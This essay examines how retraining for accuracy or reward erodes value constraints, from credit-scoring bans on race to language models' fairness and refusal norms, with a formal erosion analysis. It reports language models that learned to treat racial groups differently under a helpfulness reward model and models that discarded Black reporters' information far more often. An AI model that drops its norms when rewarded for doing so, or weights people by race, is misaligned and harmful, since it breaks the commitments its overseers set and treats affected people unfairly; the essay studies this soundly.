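# When a value constraint costs accuracy and the model is rewarded for accuracy

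## The conflict between a norm and a training objective

A value constraint is a norm, adopted for moral or social reasons, that limits what information a machine-learning model may use or what answers it may give. A model would often predict better, or earn more reward in training, if it broke such a norm. Developers usually train a model more than once, and further training aimed only at better predictions or more reward might gradually weaken the model's adherence to the norm.

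In consumer credit, for example, a lender uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, forbids a creditor to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders comply. Lenders screen each model's inputs for protected traits and their obvious stand-ins, and many never let model builders see race data.

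Including race would nevertheless improve the predictions. For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) obtained records of 79,251 personal loans from an online lending platform, along with the variables used in the platform's own model. The platform withheld its risk scores, so they trained two models, one without race and gender and one with estimates of both. The first underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them among women. The second matched the observed default rates in every group, but no lender could legally use it.

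Adding race and gender barely improves the AUC, the usual summary measure, which is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. The AUC was 0.665 without them and 0.667 with them, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely. Blattner and Nelson, in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), found that training a separate credit-scoring model for each group did little to narrow the differences in accuracy between groups. The ban therefore seems mainly to make lenders misjudge the average risk of particular groups, with little effect on how well the model ranks applicants. Even a small gain can still appeal to modellers. One vendor told Black and colleagues that modellers, asked to accept a less discriminatory model, would call a change of .000001 in the AUC meaningful.

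Borrowers' behaviour changes, and *PDx* (2025), which describes a system for forecasting credit risk, reports that static models lose accuracy in use and need continuous monitoring and retraining. Suppose the lender therefore retrains its model every month and judges each new version only by how well it predicts default.

The conflict requires a norm (leave race out), an objective that the norm hinders (predict default), and repeated updates that serve only the objective. If race carried no information about default beyond what the permitted variables supply, following the norm would not reduce accuracy. If the lender froze the model after one round, no later training could undo the norm. Repetition can matter even when modellers have no access to the race data. One lender in the interviews gives its modellers an automatic bias estimator that hides the race data, and limits the number of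 runs because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could infer the demographic information.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, put the difference between a norm and an objective into mathematical form. Let *x* stand for the model's adjustable numbers, *f*(*x*) for its error on the task, and *g*(*x*) for how far it breaks the norm. A requirement then reads:

minimise *f*(*x*) subject to *g*(*x*) ≤ ε,

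where ε is the most violation that anyone will accept. A model above ε is inadmissible however accurate it is. In practice developers often minimise *f*(*x*) + *c*·*g*(*x*) instead, with a fixed coefficient *c*. Violation then becomes one more cost, which a gain elsewhere can outweigh. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe responses and ends up producing a few in exchange for a little more helpfulness, a trade that nobody wrote down. They accept that a penalty is the right tool for a mere preference. Further training that leaves the norm out of the objective altogether is the extreme case, *c* = 0.

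In the same notation, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier measures the incentive to violate the norm. It is the amount by which the objective would improve per unit of relaxation in ε. The multiplier can be near zero even when the norm matters a great deal morally.

### Three forms of norm

The lender's rule bans an input. Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, discuss the same rule for tools that predict whether a convicted person will reoffend. Developers can follow it by withholding race during training, so that the tool never receives that information directly. The tool may still learn a proxy, a permitted feature or combination of features that carries the forbidden information, and Davies and Douglas ask whether the ban would have any moral point if the proxy were perfect.

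Regulators ban some inputs and restrict how others are used. The CFPB lets creditors use an applicant's age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as age does not count against anyone aged 62 or over. It forbids them to use aggregate statistics on how likely any category of people is to have children, even if the statistics are accurate.

A second form of norm is a requirement on outputs, namely that matched cases get equal treatment. For language models this usually means counterfactual invariance: the response should stay the same in substance when only an irrelevant trait in the prompt changes. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, take two prompts, *x* and *x′*, that differ only in the race or gender they mention. For a response *Y*, they let *H*(*Y*) stand for its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting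 information and tone, and they require for every possible value *h* that

*p*(*H*(*Y*) = *h* | *x*) ≈ *p*(*H*(*Y*) = *h* | *x′*).

The advice must be the same in both responses, though pronouns and names may differ. The model has to answer as if the trait in the prompt made no difference, so the norm forbids it from using information it already has. The norm applies only where the trait is irrelevant, so a medical question may still need a different answer for a man and a woman.

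Other output requirements don't restrict what information the model may use. One example is a limit on the fairness gap, the difference between groups in a measure such as the approval rate. Meeting such a limit may even be easier with race data. Black and colleagues report that many lenders avoid the more effective methods of reducing disparities because those methods use demographic data, which the lenders fear would break the ban on considering race. A limit on disparities can therefore conflict with a ban on considering race, and a regulator can keep one and drop the other. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed the "effects test" on April 22, 2026. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that falls harder on one group. The agency kept the ban on considering race. The change is still in dispute. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration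 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court on October 29.

Other norms ban a behaviour. "Do not guess" calls for abstention, which means declining to answer because the model does not know or the question has no answer. "Do not help with harm" calls for refusal, which means declining a request because it is harmful. Neither norm hides information from the model, so a chatbot may know in detail how a poison works and still have to withhold that from someone who wants to use it. These bans resemble the lender's problem only in that an objective which counts correct or helpful answers can rise when the model breaks them. For example, on a test with four options per question, one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a blind guess earns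 a quarter of a point on average and abstaining earns zero.

How a norm is implemented also affects whether retraining can undo it. If engineers delete the race column from the data, further training cannot restore it, and the model can get around the ban only by using a proxy for race. A language model's habit of ignoring race, or of admitting ignorance, is usually stored only in the weights, which every later round of training changes, so retraining can weaken it.

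### How training changes a model

Those numbers are the model's parameters, and training adjusts them to improve a score. The score is called a *loss* if lower is better. For a model that predicts default, a common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model put the chance of default at 10 per cent, the loss is about 0.11 when the borrower repays and 2.30 when the borrower defaults. The score is called a *reward* if higher is better, and it is usually a single number for a whole answer.

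A *gradient step* is one small adjustment. The gradient of the loss tells, for each parameter, how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter rose. The step moves every parameter slightly the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ),

where θ is the list of parameters, *L* the loss and η the size of the step. A training run repeats this many times on different batches of data. A norm affects the step directly only if it appears somewhere in *L*.

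Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data or a new reward. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers supply prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate those answers by lowering its loss on them. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) scores answers with an automatic check, such as comparing the result of a sum with the answer key or running a program against tests.

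No such check exists for a letter of condolence or advice about a job. Developers then use a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human judgements which answers people prefer. Demir and colleagues give the standard loss for training one:

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)).

Here *r* is the score, *x* the prompt, *y*⁺ the answer that people preferred and *y*⁻ the one they rejected, while σ maps the difference between the two scores to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. A reward model can also learn preferences that nobody meant to teach it. In this experiment, the reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or a male person.

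Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The objective becomes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the penalty's strength. The divergence is the average, over the model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's current probability to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models behave identically. If the reference model obeyed a norm, the penalty gives that norm some indirect protection, but it does not distinguish a change that breaks the norm from one that corrects an arithmetic mistake.

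### Erosion and drift

Suppose a model obeys a norm and is then trained further on an objective that does not include the norm. The question is whether this training systematically removes the norm, how fast, and under what conditions. "Systematically" means that repeated runs lose the norm in the same way, so one unlucky run would not count. Speed can mean violations gained per training step or per unit of reward gained, and the two measures may give different impressions of the same run. The conditions include how much accuracy the model loses by obeying the norm, the strength of any KL penalty, and whether the new training data contain cases to which the norm applies.

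A model can lose a norm through erosion or drift. *Erosion* is the loss of a constraint because breaking it raises the training reward or lowers the training loss. For example, a model may stop abstaining because its guesses earn points. *Drift* is the loss of a constraint as a side effect of training, when breaking it improves neither the reward nor the loss. If a chatbot refuses fewer harmful requests after being fine-tuned on recipes, and answering those requests did nothing to improve its score on recipes, that is drift. Changing the reward can stop erosion, but it does little about drift because the reward didn't cause it.

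Erosion and drift produce the same fall in compliance, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to change the reward for the violation and hold everything else fixed. In the four-option test, they can deduct a third of a point for each wrong answer, so that a blind guess scores ¼ − ¾ × ⅓ = 0 on average, the same as abstaining. The experimenter then trains one copy of the model under the old scoring and one under the new, on the same questions and for the same number of steps. If only the first copy stops abstaining, the cause was erosion. If both stop to the same degree, it was drift. If the second stops to a lesser degree, both contributed, and the gap between the copies measures the share of each. The questions have to be ones where the model can't rule out any option, because ruling out even one makes guessing score higher on average than abstaining.

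In the lender's version of the experiment, the model would receive each applicant's race but would already have learned not to use it. Shuffling the race labels among applicants before retraining keeps the field in the data but removes its predictive value. Any reliance on race that develops with the true labels but not with the shuffled ones is erosion. The direction of the change also helps distinguish erosion from drift. On the data of Coots and colleagues, a model that began using race and gender to improve accuracy would raise its risk estimates for Black borrowers and lower them for women, and there is no reason to expect that pattern from drift.

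An easier check is to test whether the violating answers score higher, as Demir and colleagues did for race and gender. They began with a small language model that treated matched prompts nearly alike, then trained it by reinforcement learning against a reward model for helpfulness. Its answers improved overall, and the differences between groups grew. Under each group's prompts, they then compared the scores of responses the model had written for that group with the scores of responses it had written for the other group, with words such as "he" and "she" swapped. Before the training, the two sets scored almost the same. Afterwards, the reward model gave higher scores to the responses written for the group in the prompt, so the training had rewarded the model for answering the groups differently, which is good evidence of erosion. Measuring how much of the widening this reward caused would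 require a second run against a reward model insensitive to race and gender, which Demir and colleagues leave to future work.

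## Why a norm might forbid true information, and what it costs

One reason to keep race or sex out of a model is that the data about them are wrong. If biased managers wrote the performance reviews that a hiring model learns from, women will look like worse employees than they are, and a model that ignores sex may predict real performance better. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes such errors from a harder case, in which the data are correct but record the results of injustice. For example, discrimination by employers lowers some people's wages, and a correctly recorded low wage does predict trouble repaying a loan. Better data collection would fix the reviews but wouldn't change the wages. A ban on accurate information therefore needs a justification that would still hold if the data contained no mistakes.

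### Reasons to leave accurate information unused

Hellman justifies the norm by arguing that using such information can compound an earlier injustice. Suppose Amy is a victim of domestic abuse. The abuse makes her more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that prices life insurance by risk charges her more. The insurer did not abuse her, but it uses the abuse as its reason for charging more, which adds a financial harm to the physical one. For Hellman, an actor compounds an injustice if it bases a decision on the injustice or its immediate effects and thereby deepens the harm. An employer also does this if it rejects a candidate for poor skills that resulted from the state underfunding her school, even though the employer never looks at school funding.

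Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against an action, which other reasons can outweigh. In hiring and lending, that reason may be strong enough to help only candidates who fall just short of the standard. Hellman thinks it is strong enough to rule out charging abuse victims a higher premium, but an insurer that charges them the average price may lose customers to competitors that charge them more. A law may be necessary to keep insurers charging the average price. Competition rewards using the forbidden fact, as the loss function does in training.

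The argument also applies to the use of traits other than race. Hellman imagines a lender that drops income from its model because discrimination has depressed Black applicants' pay. The lender then uses machine learning to find substitutes, such as credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination has probably shaped those too, so the new model may compound the same injustice.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accurate prediction can be objectionable but explains why by its effects on society. When a visible trait correlates with skills or income, employers and lenders begin to use it as a proxy. People with that trait come to expect this and invest less in skills that nobody will reward, which strengthens the correlation. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks concentrate the damage. Even an omniscient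 employer who picked the best future workers would reinforce this pattern, because past disadvantage leaves fewer members of the group among them. Real predictions reinforce it further, because disadvantaged people who would do well tend to resemble other high performers less, so a model that picks the people who seem most certain to do well passes over them.

Hellman and Eidelson disagree about whether history matters. Eidelson would think the case for reducing racial inequality just as strong if the same inequality had arisen innocently. Hellman's principle would then apply only if it also covered misfortune, and Hellman leaves open whether it does. They also disagree about what would defeat the case for a norm. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its criteria so that more Black applicants get mortgages, but many of the new borrowers then default and lose their homes. If this set back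 efforts to reduce racial inequality, Eidelson would favour the stricter criteria even though they produce a greater disparity in lending.

The two arguments therefore support different norms. Hellman's gives a reason not to use certain inputs, depending on what caused them. Eidelson's is about results, and it supports affirmative action for the same reason it supports bans on discrimination. A model that used race to narrow a fairness gap could satisfy Eidelson's norm while breaking the lender's rule.

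A norm may forbid the use of true information even when there is no past wrong to correct or disadvantaged group to protect. *Fair-Enough AI* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2025) gives the example of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits American health insurers from considering pre-existing conditions. Those conditions do predict medical costs, but the law makes insurers ignore them so that healthy people subsidise the care of people who are ill. Bambauer and Zarsky call this pooling, and they think developers should ask whether a decision calls for distinguishing between people at all before asking how to do it fairly.

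### Moral encroachment and Gendler's dilemma

These arguments concern what people may do with a fact, but philosophers who defend moral encroachment hold that moral stakes also affect what a person may justifiably believe. They extend a more familiar idea about practical stakes, that someone needs better evidence that a bridge is safe if lives depend on it. Rima Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), discusses a person who has good statistical evidence that Black diners tip less on average and concludes that a particular Black diner will tip badly. Basu argues that the belief itself can wrong the diner, even if it is true. On the encroachment view, the risk of wronging the diner means that the belief needs more evidence.

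Sarah Moss's *Moral Encroachment* (2018) extends the theory from outright beliefs to degrees of belief, which makes it relevant to a credit model that outputs a probability. In *Probabilistic Knowledge*, from the same year, Moss argues that people who judge an individual by statistics often have a moral duty to keep in mind that the individual may be an exception. On this view, the statistics do not give them knowledge about the person while that possibility remains open. Georgi Gardiner replies in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) that ordinary standards of evidence can already explain what is wrong with most such beliefs. For example, the believer may be too confident about one person because of a group average.

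Whether or not the theory of moral encroachment is right, it does not change how often people default. A forecaster who leaves out an informative base rate (the frequency of an outcome in a group) will on average score worse against actual outcomes, even if the theory explains why leaving it out is justified.

Tamar Szabó Gendler described this problem as a dilemma in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011). Gendler begins with the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at his Washington club in 1995 when a white woman mistook him for an attendant and asked him to fetch her coat. At a club where most of the Black people present are staff, race is evidence of who works there. Gendler argues that people in a society with such patterns either fail to absorb the base rates, and so lose true information, or absorb them and use mental effort to suppress the resulting associations.

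Katherine Puddifoot, in *Dissolving the Epistemic/Ethical Dilemma over Implicit Bias* (2017), argues that the conflict is less common than this suggests. She cites psychological research in which stereotypes distort how people perceive and remember individuals. Even a stereotype that reflects a real statistical difference can therefore lead to worse judgements, and avoiding it is often best on both moral and epistemic grounds. A defender of moral encroachment can instead deny the conflict by saying that the evidence about the club never justified the belief that Franklin was an attendant.

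Puddifoot's reply depends on weaknesses of human attention and memory that a simple statistical model may not share. For example, the credit model of Coots and colleagues estimated each group's risk more accurately when it included race and gender. In software, the counterparts of Gendler's two options are deleting the race column and training a language model not to act on statistics it has already learned.

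### When a norm costs no accuracy

A norm that limits which models a developer may use lowers accuracy only if it rules out all of the most accurate ones. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, draws on research into *model multiplicity*, which has found that many different models usually predict about equally well on a given task but make mistakes about different people. A developer can then choose one with smaller disparities and lose little or no accuracy. Finding the least discriminatory model of equal accuracy is hard, but finding one that is less discriminatory than the starting model usually isn't.

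A constraint can also appear to reduce accuracy because the labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns to predict, are biased. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but they have records only of whether the police arrested the person again. Cofone cites a meta-analysis in which police were consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. A model trained on arrests could predict rearrest perfectly and still overstate how many Black defendants will reoffend, and more arrest data would not fix this. Correcting the overstatement would lower the model's measured accuracy while bringing its predictions closer to the truth.

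Society therefore loses nothing by the norm, but the model's training score still gets worse, because the loss function compares predictions with recorded arrests. Another round of training on the same data would push the model to restore the overstatement. How strongly training pushes against a norm depends on how much the norm worsens the training score, whether or not that score measures anything useful.

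Sometimes the target is the wrong one. Bambauer and Zarsky describe a medical tool that used patients' past health costs to judge how sick they were. Black patients in the data had more often gone without treatment, for financial and other reasons, so their care had cost less than that of equally sick white patients. The tool steered doctors to offer Black patients less care. A better measure of health would make such a tool fairer and more accurate about medical need.

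Cofone concludes that fairness and accuracy have no general trade-off, because accuracy is always measured against whatever the developer chose to predict. The argument succeeds against the general claim, but particular trade-offs remain. Loan default, for example, is much closer to what a lender cares about than rearrest is to what a court cares about, so it is harder to argue that the lender is predicting the wrong thing.

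Fairness can conflict with accuracy even when fairness means equal error rates, though Cofone argues that it cannot. A developer can equalise error rates by making the model worse for the group it served better. Bambauer and Zarsky imagine a court choosing between three risk tools. The first is fairly accurate overall but more often overstates the risk of Black and male defendants. The second has the same error rate for every group but is slightly less accurate overall. The third is as accurate as the first and has equal error rates across groups, but it needs more sensitive personal data. A developer can remove unfairness caused by carelessness without sacrificing anything else, but after that has to decide which value to give up.

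### When a norm makes predictions worse for the people it protects

Bambauer and Zarsky object in particular to keeping sensitive traits out of a model's inputs. If a risk tool must give a man and a woman with the same record the same score, and women with that record reoffend less often than men, the tool overstates women's risk. Judges who rely on it may detain women who pose less danger than the men they release.

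Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, discuss a similar proposal for race. A tool could score Black and white defendants separately, weighing each fact by how well it predicts reoffending in that group. In their example, each drug conviction adds two points to a white defendant's score and one point to a Black defendant's, because police target Black Americans disproportionately for drug arrests. If a white defendant and a Black defendant each have two drug convictions and six points from other facts, the white defendant scores 10 and the Black defendant scores 8, so only the white defendant reaches the high-risk threshold of 10. Purves and Davis cite a 2020 study by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, in which access to race reduced the imbalance in errors between groups and largely preserved predictive value.

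Courts could instead keep one scoring system and set a higher threshold for Black defendants. Purves and Davis see a moral difference between this and using separate tracks, because a higher threshold puts every white defendant at a relative disadvantage in advance. Separate tracks can in principle benefit both groups, although some individuals in each will do worse. Purves and Davis leave open whether this difference makes separate thresholds impermissible.

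Whom a ban harms depends on the data. In the loan records of Coots and colleagues, the ban slightly disadvantages women, whom it is supposed to protect, because it leads to overestimates of their risk. It makes credit easier for Black borrowers to get, which may help them or may lead some into the kind of default that worries Eidelson.

Where accuracy and fairness conflict, a small loss of one may allow a large gain in the other. Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9b, an open research language model, from different points in its training in *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (2025). They gave the model sentences that mention a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one, with a "he" or "she" that clearly refers to one of the two workers, and asked for a worker's gender, with "male", "female" and "not specified" as the options. For each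 correct answer, they measured how far the model's probabilities were from full confidence in it. The fairness gap was the difference in this measure between the "male" and "female" cases. Stopping training at about 80,000 steps would have cut the gap from 0.73 to 0.05. Patel and colleagues count this as a 92.5 per cent gain in fairness for a 1.7 per cent loss of accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

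This is weak evidence about the cost of a ban like the lender's. The pronoun gives the worker's gender, so a biased answer in this test is also wrong, and the loss on LAMBADA comes from shorter training, not from withholding useful information. The experiment also covers only one small family of research models and one dataset. Still, continued training in this experiment improved a general measure of performance while a fairness gap widened.

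### The American dispute over truthful outputs

In the United States, the disagreement about accuracy has become a legal one. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to say when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports that the order named Colorado's AI law, which targeted algorithmic discrimination. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on July 1, argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a system's outputs against their reasonable expectations, even to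 comply with a state law, though honest disclosure may avert the deception. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the premise that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. The International Center for Law & Economics also objected, telling the agency that it knew of no state AI law that a company could not obey together with the FTC Act. Colorado had already replaced its law on May 14, and compliance with the new one begins on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended while a challenge by the AI company xAI continued.

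Each side's factual claim is wrong in some cases. Correcting the medical tool would make its outputs more truthful, while the ban on using race in credit scoring makes estimates of some groups' risk less truthful. But that ban is federal law, so it doesn't support an argument for overriding state laws.

### The two-urn experiment

A norm can also reduce accuracy more than it needs to because of how a model follows it. A language model that must not judge people by race can keep what a person says and ignore their race, or it can discard both. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) built an experiment to measure how much accuracy a model loses by discarding both. They needed a task in which the exact value of the discarded information was known, so they adapted one from psychology.

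A red urn and a blue urn each hold a share *p* of chips in their own colour, where *p* is more than half. Someone picks one of the urns. The language model knows *p* and the prior probability that the red urn was chosen, and it sees one chip from the chosen urn. A simulated participant, the reporter, then draws another chip from the same urn and announces its colour, telling the truth 80 per cent of the time. The model does not know this figure and has to state an estimate of the reporter's reliability, *q*, before it gives a final probability for the red urn.

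Bayes' rule fixes how much a report is worth. If the reporter announces red, the log-odds of the red urn (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the blue urn) should rise by

ℓ(*q*) = log [ ((1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1)) / (*p* − *q*(2*p* − 1)) ].

The top of the fraction is the chance of hearing "red" if the urn is red, and the bottom is the chance of hearing it if the urn is blue. Suppose *p* is 0.7 and the two urns are equally likely at first. If the model sees a red chip itself, the probability of the red urn rises to 70 per cent. If someone who is right 80 per cent of the time reports red, the probability rises to 62 per cent. If *q* is one half, the fraction equals 1, its logarithm is zero, and the report changes nothing, so a model that answers 0.5 has discarded the report.

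Arnold and colleagues gave every model configuration the same urns, chips and reports, and varied only the description of the reporter. In some sessions, the reporter was described only as "another participant". In others, the description added an irrelevant detail such as left-handedness, or a single word for race, ethnicity or nationality. Eight more descriptions combined Black or white, male or female, and professor or elementary-school pupil. They ran 30 sessions for each of the 22 descriptions on each of ten configurations from OpenAI and Anthropic, for a total of 6,600 sessions in English, and ran another 2,760 in Spanish.

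The widest gap appeared in GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller OpenAI model, at its high setting for reasoning effort. It discarded 46 per cent of reports from people described as Black and 9 per cent of those from people described as white. The other configurations behaved very differently from it and from one another:

| Model and reasoning effort | Discarded, Black reporter | Discarded, white reporter | Trust if assessed, Black | Trust if assessed, white |
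| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 15% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
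| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

In the tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, a safety layer blocked 54 per cent of all sessions before the model answered. It blocked 66 per cent of sessions with a Black reporter and 41 per cent of sessions with a white reporter.

Discarding a report seems to be a separate decision from distrusting the reporter. If models only trusted some reporters less, their estimates would spread out towards 0.5. But at most 1.4 per cent of sessions in any configuration gave an estimate between 0.5 and 0.6, while many gave exactly 0.5. The prompt defined 0.5 as "no information", which might have invited that answer, so Arnold and colleagues ran the test again without the definition. The model discarded fewer reports, but the racial gap remained, at 27 per cent against 3 per cent.

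An audit that left out the discarded reports would miss the problem and find a small bias in favour of Black reporters, because Luna trusted them slightly more when it did assess a report. Averages can also hide the gap. Luna at high effort discarded 27 per cent of the Black male professor's reports and 10 per cent of the white male professor's, but its average trust in each was 0.77 because it trusted the Black professor more when it assessed his reports. Over all descriptions, its average trust was 0.69 for Black reporters and 0.78 for white ones, while the correct value was 0.8 for both.

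Arnold and colleagues attribute the habit to alignment training, in which developers teach a model to avoid using protected traits. Many of the models' explanations mention impartiality, which gives this some support. But the most common explanation was that the model had no track record for the reporter, and the same explanation could accompany quite different estimates. The experiment also didn't include versions of the models from before alignment training, so the cause remains an inference. The habit varied with the word used. Luna cited identity in 65 per cent of the cases where it discarded a "Black" reporter's report in English. In Spanish, no explanation cited it for *negro*, while 70 per cent did for *afrodescendiente*.

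Instructions made the problem worse by leading Luna to discard more reports. When Arnold and colleagues warned Luna, running at low effort, that the reports were not always accurate, it discarded 72 per cent of those from Black reporters, up from 34, and 37 per cent of those from white reporters, up from 13. When they then told it to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the participant like any other, it discarded between 63 and 93 per cent of the reports from every group, including reporters with no description.

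Scoring the models against the truth worked better. In a longer version of the game, the same reporter made twelve reports, and after each one the model earned

1 − (*q* − *t*)²,

where *t* is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. A model does best under this rule by stating its honest estimate. With a reporter who is right 80 per cent of the time, an answer of 0.8 earns 0.84 on average, full trust earns 0.80, and discarding the report earns 0.75. The score alone did not help Luna. When it never learned which reports were true, it discarded nearly all of them in the first round and stayed at 0.5 for all twelve. When it saw the reporter's chip after each round, it started near 0.5 for everyone and raised its estimates as the record grew, by about the same amount for Black and white reporters. Claude Opus 5 began by trusting the Black reporter more, at 0.90 against 0.82, and the difference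 shrank as evidence came in. In their abstract, Arnold and colleagues report that the racial gap in trust fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of five configurations, while their results section gives that figure for all five.

The reporter's race carried no information about honesty in this game. A model could have ignored race and used every report without losing accuracy, so the whole loss came from how the models followed the norm. For the same reason, scoring against the truth rewarded equal treatment. If one group's reports had been less reliable, the same scoring would have favoured a model that began with less trust in that group, at least until each reporter's own record outweighed the group average. The models improved within a session, as they read the growing record. Arnold and colleagues did not train them on the scores, so the models' weights stayed the same.

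## What a gradient step does to a costly constraint

Training a model on a score like the one in the urn game would change its parameters and might weaken any norm that held the score down. If the model already does as well as the norm allows, how fast the norm starts to weaken depends on its Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the score would rise as the norm is relaxed.

### The price of a constraint

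For a model with parameters θ and training loss *L*, the constrained problem is to

minimise *L*(θ) subject to *g*(θ) ≤ ε,

where *g* again measures violation of the norm and ε is the limit on it. For a credit model, *g* might be the weight that the model puts on race. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) puts the fine-tuning of a language model in the same form. There, *L* is the loss on the new task, and *g* is the average rise, since before fine-tuning, in the model's loss on safe answers to a set of safety prompts. An average is a lenient measure, because a model can get much worse on a few prompts and still pass if it holds steady on many easy ones.

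The standard method adds the constraint to the loss with a coefficient λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which cannot be negative:

*L*(θ) + λ(*g*(θ) − ε).

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, list the conditions that the best permitted parameters, θ\*, and the right λ normally meet together. Two of them matter here:

∇*L*(θ\*) = −λ∇*g*(θ\*) and λ(*g*(θ\*) − ε) = 0.

∇*g* is the rate at which the violation rises as each parameter increases. The second condition requires λ to be zero whenever the model satisfies the constraint by a margin.

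The first condition is the most important. At an ordinary minimum the gradient of the loss is zero, so no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. At a constrained optimum some small changes still lower the loss, but all of them also raise *g*. If one of them left *g* unchanged, the developer could make that change without breaking the norm, and θ\* would not be the best permitted point. So the loss still has a slope at θ\*, running exactly along ∇*g*, and only the constraint keeps the model from moving down it.

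Let *p*(ε) be the lowest loss that a model can reach when the limit is ε. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that λ = −d*p*/dε wherever *p* is smooth, so λ is the rate at which the lowest reachable loss falls as the limit loosens. They also show that in convex problems, where the loss and the constraint curve only upwards like a bowl, loosening the limit by *u* lowers this loss by at most λ*u*. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) points out that stricter limits usually mean a larger λ. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), which gives every data point its own constraint, notes that when a multiplier is zero, relaxing its constraint does not lower the loss.

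### One step without the constraint

Now suppose that training continues on *L* alone. The next step moves the parameters by −η∇*L*, where η is the step size. At θ\* this equals ηλ∇*g*, so the model moves straight in the direction that raises the violation fastest. For a small step, the change in *g* is roughly its gradient multiplied by the movement:

*g*(θ\* + ηλ∇*g*) − *g*(θ\*) ≈ ηλ‖∇*g*‖²,

where ‖∇*g*‖² is the squared length of the gradient. This is the first-order erosion formula. The violation grows in proportion to the price, and if the norm is free then λ is zero, ∇*L* is zero too, and the model stays put. The same step lowers the loss by about ηλ²‖∇*g*‖². Dividing one by the other, the loss falls by λ for each unit of added violation, which is the price again.

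The whole step goes into breaking the norm because training under the constraint has already made every other small improvement.

The multiplier λ depends on the data, the norm and the range of models the developer could have trained. The length of ∇*g* also depends on how the parameters encode the model's behaviour, so two models could behave identically and have the same λ but lose the norm at different speeds. The value of λ also depends on units. If a developer measures a fairness gap in percentage points instead of fractions, λ shrinks by a factor of 100, although the model hasn't changed.

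### A worked example

Let the outcome be *y* = *x* + 0.5*z*, where *x* is a permitted feature and *z* a forbidden one. The two are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The model predicts *ax* + *bz*, and its loss is half the average squared error:

*L* = ½(1 − *a*)² + ½(0.5 − *b*)².

The rule sets *b* to 0. Only values of *b* above zero can improve the loss, so requiring *b* ≤ 0 is enough. This gives *g* = *b* and ε = 0.

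The best permitted model has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Its loss is 0.125, all of it due to the rule, because a model that used *z* freely could reach zero. At *b* = 0 the slope of the loss with respect to *b* is −0.5 and the slope of *g* is 1, so λ is 0.5. As a check, a limit of 0.1 on *b* would lower the loss by 0.045, to 0.08. This is slightly less than the reduction of 0.05 estimated by multiplying λ by 0.1.

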